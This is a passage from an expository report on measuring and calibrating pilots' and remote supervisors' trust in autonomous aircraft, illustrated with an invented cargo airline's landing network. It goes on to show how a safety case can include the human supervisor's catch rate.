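People can stare at a display without noticing what it shows because they are thinking about something else. A captain may also look away to attend to another aeroplane, not because she trusts this one. Distrust can add to the workload too. *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA paper by Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie, points out that a remote operator who does not trust her aircraft may feel compelled to keep checking the raw data, which leaves less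 attention for other tasks. Evaluators therefore need to record what else the operator had to do at the time.

### Questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so evaluators have to ask operators about it. Researchers most often use a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as suspicion of the system, and most of the others express confidence in it. One is about familiarity with the system, and a captain who had made 2,000 landings with it could truthfully rate that statement 7 whether or not she trusted the system.

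Researchers can score trust and distrust separately, or reverse the distrust ratings and average everything. The average can hide a mixed opinion. A captain who is both confident and wary might rate all 12 statements 5 out of 7. Reversing turns her five distrust ratings into 3s, so her average is (7 × 5 + 5 × 3)/12, or about 4.2. A captain who has no opinion and always chooses the middle answer gets almost the same average, 4.0.

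The scale's development gives more reason for caution. According to an expert review in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025), Jian and colleagues tested individual words, but the published scale consists of statements. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The review also calls their statistical methods non-standard and finds no reported test of validity, that is, of whether the scale measures what it is supposed to.

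*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. An airline that used it could mistake ordinary scores for high trust. The bias matters less when an evaluator compares two groups, provided it raises both groups' scores by about the same amount.

Razin and Alexander count more than 60 trust surveys for automation, robots and computers, of widely varying quality. They recommend short surveys during a task and longer ones before or after it. A survey with a single overall score can show whether someone trusts a system, while one with several parts can help explain why. But people can report only what they are aware of, so Razin and Alexander advise combining surveys with measures of behaviour and physiology.

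Even with a perfect trust scale, nobody can say whether a score of 5.5 out of 7 is too high for a network that misses the zone on 40 of 1,000 wet landings, because the two numbers are in different units. The evaluator should also ask captains to predict how many of the next 1,000 wet landings will miss the zone, so that she can compare their answers directly with the network's record. This works for fairly common errors, but few people have a useful sense of the difference between 1 failure in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

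Chancey and colleagues propose comparing the user's mental model of the system with the designer's. Each person's answers produce a network of linked ideas, such as "tailwind" and "long landing", and a statistic from 0 to 1 measures how much the links in the two networks overlap. This could identify a captain who trusts the landing system for the wrong reasons. However, her score could also be high if she and the designer shared the same mistake.

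### Why reliance needs its own measurement

Ranes and colleagues tested whether trust scores predict what pilots do. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute trials on a computer. They had to follow a target, manage resources, monitor systems and answer communications at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and received prompts to do so when their performance fell. The automation was about 70 per cent reliable in two trials and about 90 per cent in the other two. After each trial, the aviators rated their trust on the Jian scale.

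Neither these scores nor the aviators' general tendency to trust technology, measured beforehand, predicted how long they used the automation. Their use of it depended much more on the kind of task. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of the 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They also followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload.

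Usage was also similar at 70 and 90 per cent reliability. The aviators' reliance may have been poorly calibrated, but five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference. The researchers varied reliability partly by changing how quickly the automation responded, and a change in speed is less obvious than a wrong answer. A sample of 17 could also miss a moderate link between trust and reliance. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, Hartzler and Scielzo did find more high-trust behaviour when people reported high trust.

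The Army result is therefore weak evidence that trust and reliance are unrelated. But experienced pilots' questionnaire scores did not predict which of them would use the automation, which is good evidence that an airline should measure reliance directly rather than infer it from a questionnaire. If captains' scores rise after a training course, the airline still has to check whether they accept fewer bad landings.

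### Physiological signals

Sensors can record heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size continuously while the operator works. But Ranes and colleagues report that every suitable physiological measure in their earlier review tracked arousal, which they consider closer to stress than to trust. They recorded eye and heart data in their own study but left it out of the analysis of trust.

If a captain's heart rate rises as the aeroplane passes 30 metres, she may distrust the network, but she may also be responding to a radio call or the ordinary tension of a landing. Evaluators can compare her heart rate on similar approaches flown by hand and by the network, which helps rule out some of the other causes. Physiological measurements are most useful for showing when something affected her, so that evaluators can check the other records for that moment.

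### The University of Iowa flights

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory combined several of these measures aboard two-seat L-29 jet trainers for ACE, DARPA's air-combat programme. The laboratory's *Two Instrumented Jet Aircraft* (2021) describes onboard software that recorded the pilot's physiological state and performance together with the aircraft's state, so researchers could match a change in gaze to a particular turn.

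*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine short combat scenarios in live flight. Each pilot managed the mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, calculated their mental workload in real time and recorded how well they did the mission task.

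The researchers identified three possible indicators of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's workload. They validated these against conventional questionnaires. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can collect such measures during violent manoeuvres, but weaker evidence that the measures capture trust, because the questionnaires have problems of their own. Workload also depends on the fight itself. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a thesis from the same university, Thompson (2022) set out to find how workload changes with factors such as the distance between the aircraft.

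*Automating Flight Control*, an article on the programme, explains that the agent generated control inputs for the jet, which a safety pilot in the cockpit carried out. Evaluation pilots who knew this may have trusted the safety pilot as well as the software, and no sensor could distinguish trust in the pilot from trust in the software.

Highland and colleagues measured trust but left to future work the essential step of sorting it into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. That requires a measure of how well the agent was performing at each moment. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* likewise describes comparing pilots' trust with the software's capabilities as the next step. Taylor, who worked on this problem at SoarTech, reported that the agent's chance of winning was hard to estimate.

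According to DARPA (2023), the US Air Force Test Pilot School held a trust event in simulators in January 2023, and trust-calibration flights in the X-62A were due later that year. It is unclear whether anyone has published results from either. The L-29s also supported "Have Fortitude", a Test Pilot School project on trust in autonomy, during a deployment to Edwards Air Force Base, but DVIDS, a US military news service, gives no findings.

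A later Iowa experiment, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), measured pilots' gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust during live combat manoeuvres. As in the earlier flights, the agents only appeared to be in control. Pilots' trust and task performance were higher, and their workload lower, when they flew with a system designed to direct their attention than when they flew without it. The higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots trusted the agents too little without the system.

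### Testing for lag after an update

Razin and Alexander recommend checking whether established trust is still warranted whenever a system learns or changes, but they do not give a procedure. The cargo airline could check this with three groups of 30 captains in a simulator. The first group supervises March's network and then, without a break, April's. The second supervises only April's, to show how captains behave without habits formed on March's. The third supervises March's throughout, to show whether practice or boredom alone changes captains' behaviour.

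The lag is the number of landings the first group needs after the change to close most of the gap with the second group. Evaluators can compare the groups in blocks of 20 landings. If four landings in each block go wrong, one captain's four decisions about them are too few to interpret, but 30 captains make 120 such decisions. Treating those decisions as independent, evaluators can estimate the share of bad landings the captains accept to within about 9 percentage points.

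A simple model gives an idea of how long the lag could last. Suppose a captain expects a good touchdown with probability T and revises this after every landing:

new T = T + 0.05 × (outcome − T),

where the outcome is 1 for a good touchdown and 0 for a bad one. After an update, the average gap between her expectation and the network's new performance shrinks by 5 per cent with each landing. It halves after 14 landings and falls to a tenth after 45. If the update affects only wet landings, and one landing in ten is wet, she needs about 450 landings to see 45 wet ones. At 2,000 landings a year, that takes nearly three months, and engineers will have replaced the network twice more by then.

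The airline should test both updates that improve the network and updates that make it worse, since captains may adjust to them at different speeds. It should also tell only some captains about the update. It could tell another group about an update that never happened, which would show how much the announcement alone changes their behaviour.

Acceptance rates can miss a lag in captains' trust when the network's errors shift from one condition to another. If April's network makes as many errors as March's but makes them in crosswinds instead of tailwinds, captains may keep accepting 80 per cent of its plans while overriding plans they should accept. Evaluators should therefore calculate d′ separately for each wind condition. They can also ask captains for a quick trust rating after every landing, as Yang and colleagues did with their picture-recognition aid, to see whether captains' opinions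 change before their behaviour does.

### From the simulator to the flight deck

Most of the experiments behind these methods used students or other volunteers who risked little. Trust involves vulnerability, but a student who accepts a bad landing on a screen loses a few points at most. Students also have no flying skill to compare with the system's, no licence to lose and no years of uneventful service to dull their attention. These differences could raise or lower reliance, so an evaluator can't correct for them by adding a fixed margin.

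People may also behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, gives a medical example of this "laboratory effect". AI systems that read medical images helped doctors detect cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary practice they raised costs without improving detection. Captains who know that an evaluator is counting their overrides may likewise monitor the software more closely than they would on a routine flight.

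Testing professionals removes some of the doubt about whether laboratory results apply to them. For this reason, in the study of fighter pilots and unreliable drones that PsyPost reported, researchers tested 13 experienced pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. But a simulator leaves out some of the danger and physical strain of flight. When pilots tried SoarTech's displays in virtual reality, Taylor expected a warning of hard turns to be more useful in real flight, where they would feel the forces.

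Flight records avoid the artificial setting but have their own gaps. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), the review of more than 200 flight hours mentioned earlier, reanalysed tests that engineers had flown to develop and demonstrate their software. Researchers who reanalyse past flights can study only what was recorded at the time, and these flights were not designed to separate trust from workload.

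Student experiments are still an inexpensive way to compare designs, such as two alarm settings, before using captains' time. But an airline should not assume that its captains will match the students' acceptance rates or lags. It could measure the same captains in the simulator and then during supervised flights, using the same eye tracker and questions. If a captain checks the display every second in the simulator but every four seconds in service, the airline should not rely on her simulator results to show that she would catch a failure in time.

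## Correcting overtrust and undertrust

Suppose tests show that three captains at the invented cargo airline accept landings in which the network lets the aeroplane drift sideways. One captain believes the network keeps the aeroplane on the centreline in any wind. Another knows about the drift, but her display doesn't show the crosswind. The third knows about the drift and has a display that shows the crosswind, but is busy with another aeroplane. All three rely on the network too much, but a course about crosswinds would help only the first.

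| Cause | How evaluators can recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the system | The captain's predictions differ from the network's test results | Training or a briefing |
| Poor information in the moment | She predicts well, but judges landings better when the display shows more | A different display |
| Too little time to check | She catches errors when she has only one landing to watch | Fewer landings, or more time between them |

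Lack of time has the simplest remedy, which is to space out the tasks. If a supervisor handles six landings an hour at random times, and each needs her full attention for 17 seconds, there is about a 13 per cent chance in any hour that at least two overlap. No amount of training would let her watch two landings properly at once, but scheduling them a minute apart prevents the overlap.

### Training with failures

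People may need to experience a failure before they guard against it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) reports on 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults.

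In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent failed to respond in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. At the second miss, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, so the first group seems to have learned much the same lesson from a single failure. An airline can't let its supervisors learn this way in service, because the first failure may destroy an aeroplane.

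The training did not help with a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the end of the test. In that case, 74 per cent of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of them had looked at all the readings that would have exposed the mistake. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful while the aid was silent.

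The two experiments are good evidence that people learn to guard against the particular failures they have met. They are weaker evidence about how large the benefit is or how long it lasts, because the groups were small and, in the experiment with missed faults, the test came straight after training. Wrong advice may also be harder to handle than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that when reliable automation failed for the first time, incorrect advice reduced people's accuracy far more than missing advice did.

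Training on obvious failures may likewise leave subtle ones undetected, although neither training experiment tested this. Suppose captains learn to catch 95 per cent of landings in which the network veers sharply, but only 30 per cent of those in which it drifts slowly or lines up with a taxiway. If four in five real failures are subtle, the captains will catch

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 30 = 43 per cent of them.

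Captains would still score 95 per cent on a final exam that contained only sharp turns. The course should therefore include subtle failures of each known kind. It should also include good landings that look odd, such as a safe correction for a gust, or captains may learn to override anything unusual. Since failures are far rarer in service than in a simulator, instructors need to tell captains the real rate.

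Lyons and colleagues recommend practice at the limits of a system's performance, including scenarios with poor communications or conflicting sensor readings. They would give trainees a lot of help at first and withdraw it as they improve, which is called instructional scaffolding. For the cargo aeroplane, an instructor could slow the 17-second landing to a minute, point out the first sign of drift and ask the captain to explain it. Later she would repeat the landing at full speed without help. By practising in crosswinds of 8, 10 and 12 metres per second, she would see how the network behaves below, at and above its limit of 10 metres per second.

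A captain who trusts the network too little needs to see it succeed. If she keeps taking over wet landings, a simulator can restart each landing from the moment she took over and let the network finish it. If the network lands well in 48 of 50, she has evidence she would never have collected in service, provided the simulator reproduces wet runways accurately.

### Three levels of transparency

A display can help a captain who understands the network in general but cannot tell what it is doing now. Transparency here means giving operators the information they need to understand a system and anticipate what it will do. The situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model divides this information into three levels.

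| Level | Information | Example from the cargo aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current action and plan | Landing on runway 27, pitching up 2 degrees |
| 2 | Reasons | Levelling off early because of a tailwind |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | Touchdown 480 metres past the threshold, give or take 60 |

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that operators in simulations from two projects, Autonomous Squad Member and IMPACT, consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment on managing several uncrewed vehicles in which extra transparency did not increase workload. These results are encouraging, but the simulation findings come from the transparency model's own developers, and better performance does not by itself show that operators' trust had become more accurate.

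All three levels can also be wrong together. If the landing network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the display will show a landing on runway 27, a reason based on its markings and a predicted touchdown on the centreline. More detail from the same network would make the error more convincing. The display should also show independent information, such as the runway's position from a map and satellite navigation.

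Reasons are the hardest level to provide for a neural network, which Lyons and colleagues count among the kinds of software people find least intuitive. They suggest explaining a system's inner workings mainly in training, because the detail could overload an operator during a demanding task. A captain with 17 seconds has time to take in the current action and the projected touchdown, but probably not the reasons for that action.

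### When explanations make overtrust worse

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) ran 15 sessions in which people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. Software estimated each person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness at every step. On four occasions when estimated trust was too high, the chatbot added an explanation that gave more context without correcting its answer. Estimated trust rose on three of those occasions, and the gap between trust and trustworthiness narrowed on only one. When estimated trust was too high and the chatbot showed only a fixed warning, trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions.

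Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap all six times, but partly because the software counted every correction as evidence of trustworthiness. A researcher also chose when to intervene, so the experiment is weak evidence of what caused each change. It measured trust and did not show that explanations led anyone to accept wrong advice. The broader concern has more support in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, where Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) review research in which explanations increased trust without reliably improving decisions. They warn that people may treat an explanation as an argument for the answer instead of evidence to check.

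They also cite experiments on a different remedy, in which people who had to commit to their own judgement before seeing an AI's advice were less likely to rely on it too much, even when they received explanations. The cargo airline could ask a captain to mark the runway on the camera image before the display reveals the network's choice. This would directly check for the taxiway error, though she would have to do it before the last 60 metres.

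### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the estimated probability that an output is right. The estimate is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the outputs marked 90 per cent are right, and engineers can check this by counting how many are. With 400 independent landings marked 90 per cent, they can measure the true success rate to within about 3 percentage points.

A good overall result can still hide a serious problem. Suppose the cargo aeroplane's display gives 1,000 landings a 90 per cent chance of touching down in the intended zone:

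| Runway | Landings marked 90 per cent | In the zone | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 900 | 846 | 94 per cent |
| Wet | 100 | 54 | 54 per cent |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90 per cent |

The display is perfectly calibrated on average, but a captain who trusts it on a wet runway will greatly overestimate the chance of a successful landing. If half the landings marked 90 per cent were on wet runways, only 74 per cent of all landings with that mark would succeed. Engineers therefore need to check the display's confidence separately for each important condition, and to repeat the checks after every update, because an update may change how often landings marked 90 per cent succeed.

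Networks can also give high-confidence outputs for inputs unlike any in their training data. Ventura and colleagues used an AI to check pictures of skin lesions for cancer. One picture received a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11, which meant the picture differed greatly from the training images. A captain would similarly need a separate warning that the runway looked unlike those in the training images.

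People may not use such a warning well. Ventura and colleagues gave 418 UK adults one of five introductions to an AI, then showed each person 15 lesion cases. Only an introduction that disclosed the AI's limitations, such as sensitivity to small rotations or changes in brightness, reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. Ratings did not become steadily more accurate with experience, and the set of cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The participants were members of the public judging unfamiliar medical images, so trained captains might do better.

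Confidence displays help least with the rarest failures, because few people would act differently on 99.9 and 99.99 per cent.

### Adaptive trust calibration

A fixed display gives every captain the same information, whether she trusts the network too much or too little. Chancey and colleagues at NASA propose adaptive trust calibration, in which the system adjusts to the operator:

- It collects information about her state, such as fatigue and workload, and about how well she and the automation are performing together.
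- From her control actions, and perhaps her eye movements, it builds an estimate of what she believes about the automation.
- If that estimate suggests that her trust is wrong, it adds or removes information on the display, directs her attention to something important, or schedules training.

Chancey and colleagues did not test the idea. They suggest that developers could first try it on passenger displays in air taxis, where mistakes would not endanger the flight, and say it would need extensive testing before use in safety-critical systems. They also warn that a system that misreads a user could make that person's trust less accurate.

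Ding and colleagues' chatbot software shows how easily this can happen. It calculated

gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness

on a scale from 0 to 1, and intervened when the gap was too large in either direction. Every session began with a finding of undertrust, because the software took the chatbot's starting trustworthiness from its score of 0.925 on a general benchmark. People's starting trust averaged 0.658, so the software was comparing two numbers that did not measure the same thing. Across the sessions, it found trust wrong on 103 of 144 steps. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold, but triggered the fewest interventions as a share of steps.

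Even a fairly accurate detector would often be wrong about individuals. Suppose 10 of the airline's 100 captains overtrust the network, and the detector flags 80 per cent of them but also 20 per cent of the others. It will flag 8 captains correctly and 18 incorrectly. Advising all 26 to be more cautious may correct fewer cases of overtrust than it creates of undertrust.

A system that corrects operators' trust could make its most serious errors at critical moments. For example, a captain who notices a slight drift may start checking the display every second. If the system classifies this as undertrust, it might show her reassuring information just as she is about to discover a real failure.

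### Trust repair and manipulation

Trust repair means restoring trust after a failure. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot made navigation errors while guiding people through a virtual building. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to lead them to an exit. An explanation or apology immediately after the errors had no effect on trust, but the same message given just before people decided whether to follow the robot restored their trust completely.

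The robot was equally good at finding its way in both cases, so the experiment shows how to raise trust whether or not that trust is warranted. Adaptive trust calibration would give designers similar power over captains' trust. An airline that wanted to save fuel could tune the cues to reduce overrides, possibly without the captains ever knowing.

To limit this danger, every cue should be true, and the system should never hide a warning to raise trust. Developers should judge the system by how many correct decisions captains make, not by how rarely they override the network. Captains should be able to see the system's estimate of their trust and say when it is wrong. After a failure, the airline should try to rebuild trust only once engineers have fixed the fault and tested the fix. Until then, captains are right to trust the network less in the conditions where it failed.

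### Transparency and training as part of verification

Lyons and colleagues argue that transparency and scenario-based training should be part of verification and validation. They reason that if certifiers count on a human to handle untested situations, developers should show that this person can judge when to rely on the system.

They propose to verify a system's trustworthiness through what it communicates about its purpose, tasks, reasoning, surroundings and division of work with the operator. Designers, testers and users would look for different things. To assess how the cargo aeroplane reads its surroundings, designers would check that the sensors detect relevant changes, and testers would check that changes in the sensor data correspond to real ones. Users would need to know how the aeroplane's abilities vary with the weather. Operators would then work through increasingly difficult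 scenarios with the system to validate their trust in it.

The argument is convincing when a safety claim depends on the operator. If the cargo airline expects a captain to stop a sideways drift, its developers should test whether she can do so with the display and training she will have in service. A fault in the display or training would then count as a fault in the system.

The proposal is less convincing as a way to reduce other testing, which Lyons and colleagues hope it might do. A captain's opinion of the network is not evidence that it works, and a clear display could persuade her to trust a bad network. Part of the proposal does not suit learned components, because it asks designers to trace behaviour back to code. Developers should add these tests to the proofs and simulations they already need.

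### After an update

April's network has corrected March's long landings in tailwinds, but it sometimes drifts in crosswinds. Before it enters service, supervisors need to know:

- which version each aeroplane is running, since a staged release puts both in the air at once
- which errors have become more or less common, and under what conditions
- what to watch for or do differently
- what has stayed the same, such as the monitor and backup controller
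- which conditions engineers have tested only in simulation

A short note is enough if the update does not change what supervisors should watch for or do. Supervisors need simulator practice if the update introduces a new kind of error, requires a different response, extends the operating domain or changes the meaning of a familiar display. The life-support experiment suggests that a written warning may not be enough in these cases.

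Evaluators can check whether a briefing worked by asking captains for predictions before and after it. Suppose April's network drifts on 4 of every 100 landings in strong crosswinds. If a captain predicted no drifts before the briefing and still predicts none, it has not corrected her overtrust. If she now predicts 40 in every 100, it has replaced overtrust with undertrust. Chancey and colleagues' comparison of mental models could also show whether she now connects drift with crosswinds and no longer expects long landings in tailwinds.

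A captain can predict the right number and still look in the wrong place, so she should also supervise a mix of simulated crosswind and tailwind landings without knowing which will go wrong. If 59 captains chosen at random each face the new drift once and all of them stop it, the airline can be 95 per cent confident that its captains would fail to stop it less than 5 per cent of the time under similar conditions.

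Repeating this every month would take captains a lot of time, which is another reason to retrain the network less often. Until they have had more practice, captains who fail the check can supervise only aeroplanes that still run March's version.

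## Building a safety case that includes the human supervisor

The developers of the invented cargo aeroplane now have proofs, simulated landings, a monitor, an update procedure and test results for captains. (All figures for the aeroplane are also invented.) An authority still has to decide whether these show that the landing function is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins (2025) explains in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that the idea developed in response to disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

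A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the monitor misses no more than 1 failure in 1,000". Evidence is a test result, proof or record, and the argument is the reasoning that connects it to the claim. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* compares the developer's task to a defence lawyer's. Both must explain how the evidence supports their case rather than just hand over documents, but the developer also has the burden of proof.

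Assumptions are statements that the developers rely on without proving. For example, 30,000 perfect simulated landings support a claim about real ones only if the simulator behaves like the aeroplane. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a virtual copy of UK airspace, recommends stating assumptions openly so that outsiders can judge the argument and suggest how to fill its gaps.

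### A short case for the landing function

The main claim is that, within its operating domain, the landing function and its safeguards allow no more than one hazardous landing in 10 million. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The function fails on no more than 1 landing in 10,000 | 30,000 simulated landings without a failure, and proofs that limit its commands | New weights, conditions outside the domain, or flights that the simulator fails to reproduce |
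| The monitor misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of those failures | A test in which it caught all 2,995 failures, and a design that doesn't use the camera | A kind of failure absent from the test, or a fault that affects both the network and the monitor |
| The backup controller prevents a hazardous landing whenever it takes over | A proof of the height it needs, and flight tests of the climb | Ice that weakens the climb, a longer delay, or a failure too close to the ground |
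| Updates keep the first three claims true | Change records, repeated proofs and tests, and staged releases | An unrecorded change, or a version that skipped a test |
| The supervisor stops a stated share of the failures that the monitor misses | Unexpected failures during realistic supervision | More landings per supervisor, a new display, or an unfamiliar kind of error |

The third claim is false unless the developers add a second backup for the last few metres, where it is too late to respond to a failure by climbing. The calculations below assume they have added one.

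Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument covers only what directly causes or prevents a hazard, such as the monitor's miss rate. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the evidence, such as comparisons between the simulator and real flights. The operational argument covers what the airline must keep doing, such as limiting each supervisor to one landing at a time. If developers mix the three, a reader may struggle to find the reasoning about risk among pages on staff training and software tools.

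Somebody also has to take responsibility for the whole case. The Military Aviation Authority says that in commercial aviation the manufacturer, maintenance organisation and airline each argue for the safety of their own part. It thinks this works because airlines operate in stable, well-understood conditions. Monthly retraining and remote supervision make conditions less stable. The manufacturer might assume that captains will catch 90 per cent of what the monitor misses, while the airline doubles the captains' workload without knowing that the manufacturer's calculation depends on that workload.

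### How shared causes change the combined risk

A hazardous landing now requires the function to fail, the monitor to miss the failure and the supervisor not to stop it:

P(hazardous landing) = P(function fails) × P(monitor misses, given that failure) × P(supervisor does not stop it, given both).

The original target relies on the monitor's misses being independent of the function's failures. The table compares that case with one where a shared cause, such as low sun, makes the monitor miss 10 per cent of the function's failures.

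| Monitor misses | Supervisor catches | Hazardous landings, per landing | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | Not counted | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 50 years |
| 10 per cent | None | 10⁻⁵ | 2 a year |
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 5 years |
| 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 a year |

If even 1 in 1,000 of the function's failures has a cause that also makes the monitor miss it, the monitor's overall miss rate doubles to about 2 in 1,000. To keep the increase below 10%, the developers would have to show that fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 has such a cause. That would take about 30,000 realistic failures, but the fleet has only 20 a year.

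The developers therefore have to base this part of the argument mainly on the design. They should list everything that the network and monitor both depend on, including electrical power, height readings and the runway map, and separate as much of it as they can. Grosvenor and colleagues cite nuclear power, where the main worry is a software fault present in every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs. They add that a network's confidence in its own output can't replace an independent check, because it shares the network's blind spots. Different designs help, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that they don't guarantee independence.

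### Measuring how often the supervisor catches a failure

The supervisor's catch rate must be based on the failures that the monitor misses, which she has to catch without an alarm. If she watches through the aeroplane's camera, the low sun that caused the network's error may also hide the runway from her. Suppose supervisors catch 95 per cent of failures in clear light and 30 per cent in low sun. If low sun causes nearly all the monitor's misses, the safety case must use 30 per cent rather than the average across all conditions.

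Tate considers a system trustworthy only if the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. He therefore argues that a self-driving car cannot be trustworthy if it needs a person to act suddenly after hours of boredom. The National Research Council also warns against designs that leave a human as the last safeguard when automation fails.

The evidence on vigilance supports these warnings. In the experiments described earlier, most students who had never seen the life-support aid miss a fault responded too late the first time it missed one, and other people missed more failures when they had a second task. A captain who notices a drift also has to correct it, perhaps with little recent practice at flying by hand. These findings make a 90 per cent catch rate after five uneventful years doubtful, but they come mostly from students and much shorter periods, so the cargo airline can't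 copy their figures directly into its safety case.

A more reliable function may lower the catch rate further, because captains see fewer failures and have less reason to look for them. Suppose the monitor misses 10 per cent of failures and captains catch 90 per cent of the rest. If engineers halve the function's failure rate but captains' catch rate falls to 80 per cent, the risk is

0.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁶,

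exactly what it was before. If the catch rate falls to 30 per cent, the risk more than triples. Developers should therefore measure it again after a major improvement, as well as after a change that seems to make things worse.

Captains expect failures in an ordinary simulator test, but an airline could surprise captains who supervise remotely. It could show each captain one simulated landing during a normal shift, without telling her which it was, and make it fail in a way the monitor would miss. It would have to do this when she had no real aeroplane to watch. If 90 of the 100 captains stopped the failure, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that the catch rate was at least 84 per cent. At that lower figure, the risk is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

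Captains might become more alert once they knew about the hidden tests. The developers could count this benefit as long as the airline kept running the tests, so continued testing would become a condition of the safety case.

However, captains could not realistically catch enough failures to meet the target. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of failures, captains would have to catch 99 per cent of the failures it misses to bring the risk back to 10⁻⁷. To demonstrate that rate, the airline would need 299 surprise tests without a miss, but it has only 100 captains. If low sun causes nearly all the shared failures, the developers would do better to exclude low-sun conditions from the operating domain.

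### AMLAS and the Overarching Properties

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give developers reusable argument patterns for the safety case of a learned component, and a process for producing the evidence. The six stages of the process cover, in order, the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, testing and installation in the larger system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that a team must produce. For the landing network, the evidence would include a justification of the training images and the results of tests on runways it wasn't trained on.

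The Overarching Properties, which grew out of an FAA workshop, set out what must be true of a finished product and leave developers to choose how to show it. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, list three:

- **Intent.** The written description of the system's behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what stakeholders, regulations and the safety assessment require.
- **Correctness.** The system does what that description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
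- **Innocuity.** Any part that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Intent corresponds roughly to validation, and correctness to verification. Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify which weights the specification does not require. The developers could instead argue that the limiter and monitor contain any unwanted behaviour, but that argument again depends on whether failures have shared causes.

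*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete method of compliance without refinement. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate because it lets developers apply the properties to technology that existing standards don't cover. They point to trials on several learned systems, including one that guides aircraft to a runway. In another trial, on a network that monitors a battery's health, the evaluators established innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness because the data did not represent real use well enough. This result is good evidence that the properties can expose a gap, but not that an authority would accept them as a route to approval. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway says his description of them is not official guidance.

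The two methods work well together. A team could use AMLAS to produce evidence about the network and the Overarching Properties to check what that evidence establishes about the aeroplane. Neither method covers the supervisor, because AMLAS concerns the learned component and the Overarching Properties define the implementation as hardware and software. The developers have to add the claim about the supervisor's catch rate and connect it to the safety assessment.

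### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. People who set out to argue that a system is safe are at risk of it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid. According to Hawkins, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds.

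On 2 September 2006, fuel ignited on a hot pipe inside Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft flying over Afghanistan. The fire killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft's manufacturer had completed a safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

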